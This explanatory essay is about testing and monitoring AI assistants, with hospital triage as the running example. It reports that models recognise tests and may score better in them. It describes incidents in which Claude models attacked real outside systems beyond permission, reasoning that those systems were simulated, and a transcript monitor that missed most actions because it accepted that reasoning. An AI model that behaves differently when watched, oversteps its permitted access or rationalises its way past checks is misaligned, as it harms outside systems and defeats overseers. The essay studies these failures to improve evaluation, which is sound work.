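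This detail is more troublesome than a typo because it separates test cases from real ones. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of test cases as tests. It is right with probability $a$ on those and $b$ on everything else, including all real messages. Its measured accuracy is

$$ra+(1-r)b$$

With $r = 0.9$, $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.90$, the model scores 98.1% in the test and 90% in use. If it recognises every test, the test score doesn't depend on $b$, so more tests of the same kind provide no information about accuracy in use. The early COVID-19 image collections had a similar flaw, since an image's label could be predicted from its source.

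Models have shown signs of recognising tests for some time. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes its approach, but he is extrapolating from two models.

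More signs of recognition don't prove that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but few signs would not be very reassuring, since a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and advises reading its results alongside the findings on test recognition. The same caution applies to GPT-6 Astra's score of 0% for going beyond its permitted target.

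### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

People usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in use. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes the reverse. During security exercises, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected.

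The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context, they were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. In reruns, making the evidence clearer did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing its task.

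Another model, an internal research model, inferred that it was working on a copy of the entire internet. It later identified its target as a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Someone who read only the original transcript could easily have concluded that the model reliably stops when its target is real.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission to attack. When reruns included clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. This supports treating permission as a relevant detail.

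Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its tests before release. None of those tests included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In a simulated version the company has since built, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that the infrastructure or the people it was dealing with were fake, which was true this time. The newer models might therefore behave better on real systems than these percentages suggest. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world, partly because the software that ran the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour.

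The incidents are weak evidence about how a triage assistant would behave. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack. The incidents are much stronger evidence about the limits of testing, because they show that a model can misjudge whether its situation is real and act on that mistake, and an ordinary test would miss this.

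### Trials, staged release and retesting

A hospital can test how the assistant handles its own patients' messages by running a *silent trial*, in which the assistant processes real messages but nobody sees its answers until staff compare them with the nurses' decisions. The trial uses the hospital's actual mix of cases, and nothing in the messages marks them as a test. But the assistant can't ask patients questions during the trial, and the trial can't show whether patients would follow its advice.

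A randomised trial at the hospital would cover this and could include a control group. Without one, Bean and colleagues could not have told that the chatbots didn't help people. But trials are slow. The team finished collecting data in October 2024 and the study came out in February 2026, by which time OpenAI had moved on from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Staged release limits the harm from a fault that testing missed. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to all paying users over the following days. A few days may be enough to notice a common fault but not a rare one. The first users may also differ from those who come later.

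Retesting after each update works best if the hospital compares the old and new versions case by case. Both versions might be wrong on three of 300 cases, but if the errors fall on different cases, the update has put different patients at risk. If the hospital instead tests each version on a separate set of cases, it needs about 2,300 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a small rise in the flip rate, from 1% to 2%.

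Tests can miss an important difference between two versions of a model. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that it couldn't finish a task. The version trained without these exercises did slightly worse on tests of whether it acted as intended, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

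### Monitoring live cases

Consistency and invariance are easier to monitor after release than accuracy. Each night, software could send 100 of the day's messages to the assistant again, once unchanged and once with the spelling corrected, and flag any change in the urgency it assigns. In a month, this would produce about 3,000 pairs of each kind, enough to detect a rise from 1% to 2% in how often the urgency changes. These checks could also reveal an update that the developer hadn't announced.

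It would not reveal a mistake the assistant makes every time. To find those, nurses would have to review a random sample of answers and follow up patients the assistant had advised to stay at home. Patients who got worse and went to another hospital would otherwise be missing from the records.

Reviewing large numbers of conversations requires software, which can also miss things. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access, which contained a fourth. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

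Anthropic also checked whether several of its AI monitors, which look for dangerous behaviour, would have caught the first three incidents. Those designed to block dangerous actions as they happen did well. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning would have hurt detection in the incident with the research model, though, because the monitor raised the alarm only after reading what the model had written about the harm it had caused.

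### Forecasting consistency from a single run

Ideally, an assistant would warn staff about an unstable answer before anyone acts on it. Running every message ten times would reveal most unstable answers, but it is slow and expensive, especially with reasoning models. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a second model to estimate the result of repeated runs from a single run.

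Their *forecaster* reads the prompt, the model's written reasoning and its answer. One version predicts how likely the model is to give the same answer when run on the prompt again. Another predicts how much less likely that answer would become without a particular part of the prompt. To make the training data, the researchers ran the original model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version. For the second task, they kept only prompts that had produced the same answer in at least 70% of the original runs, so that ordinary variation would not be mistaken for an effect of the removal.

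The researchers scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecaster puts the cases in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. For a small Qwen model, the forecaster scored 0.740 on reruns and 0.653 on removals. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same reasoning without special training. GPT-5.4 scored 0.224 on reruns and 0.417 on removals, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.267 and 0.522. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the two models' estimated computing power.

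The forecasts were much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of question. In tests with another small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the researchers trained the forecaster on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, before and after a short period of extra training on that set:

| Unfamiliar questions | Reruns, before | Reruns, after | Removals, before | Removals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.368 | 0.641 |
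| Logic puzzles | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.661 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.650 | 0.846 |

On the logic puzzles, the forecaster's initial ranking for reruns was no better than chance. A hospital therefore could not assume that a forecaster trained on chest pain would work for headaches, and a shift in the mix of cases could make the warnings unreliable when staff most needed them. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would require much broader training.

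Levy and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning contains information about future behaviour that an ordinary reader misses. Their results support this for reruns, where leaving out the reasoning reduced the OLMo forecaster's score from 0.568 to 0.316. For removals, the score fell only slightly, from 0.723 to 0.714, so nearly all the useful information was already in the prompt and the answer.

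A hospital whose nurses can check 5% of answers could use such forecasts to choose which ones to check. Forecasts of how removing words would change an answer could also show that it depended on "sorry to bother you", which would be a fault, or on "at rest", which would be correct. The study tested only removals, so it doesn't show whether a forecaster could predict the effect of a typo or a change of tone.

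Most hospitals couldn't build a forecaster themselves, because the best forecasters started as copies of the model whose behaviour they predicted, and developers of commercial models rarely release the parameters needed to make a copy. The developer would have to supply the forecaster, then retest and perhaps retrain it after each update to the model.
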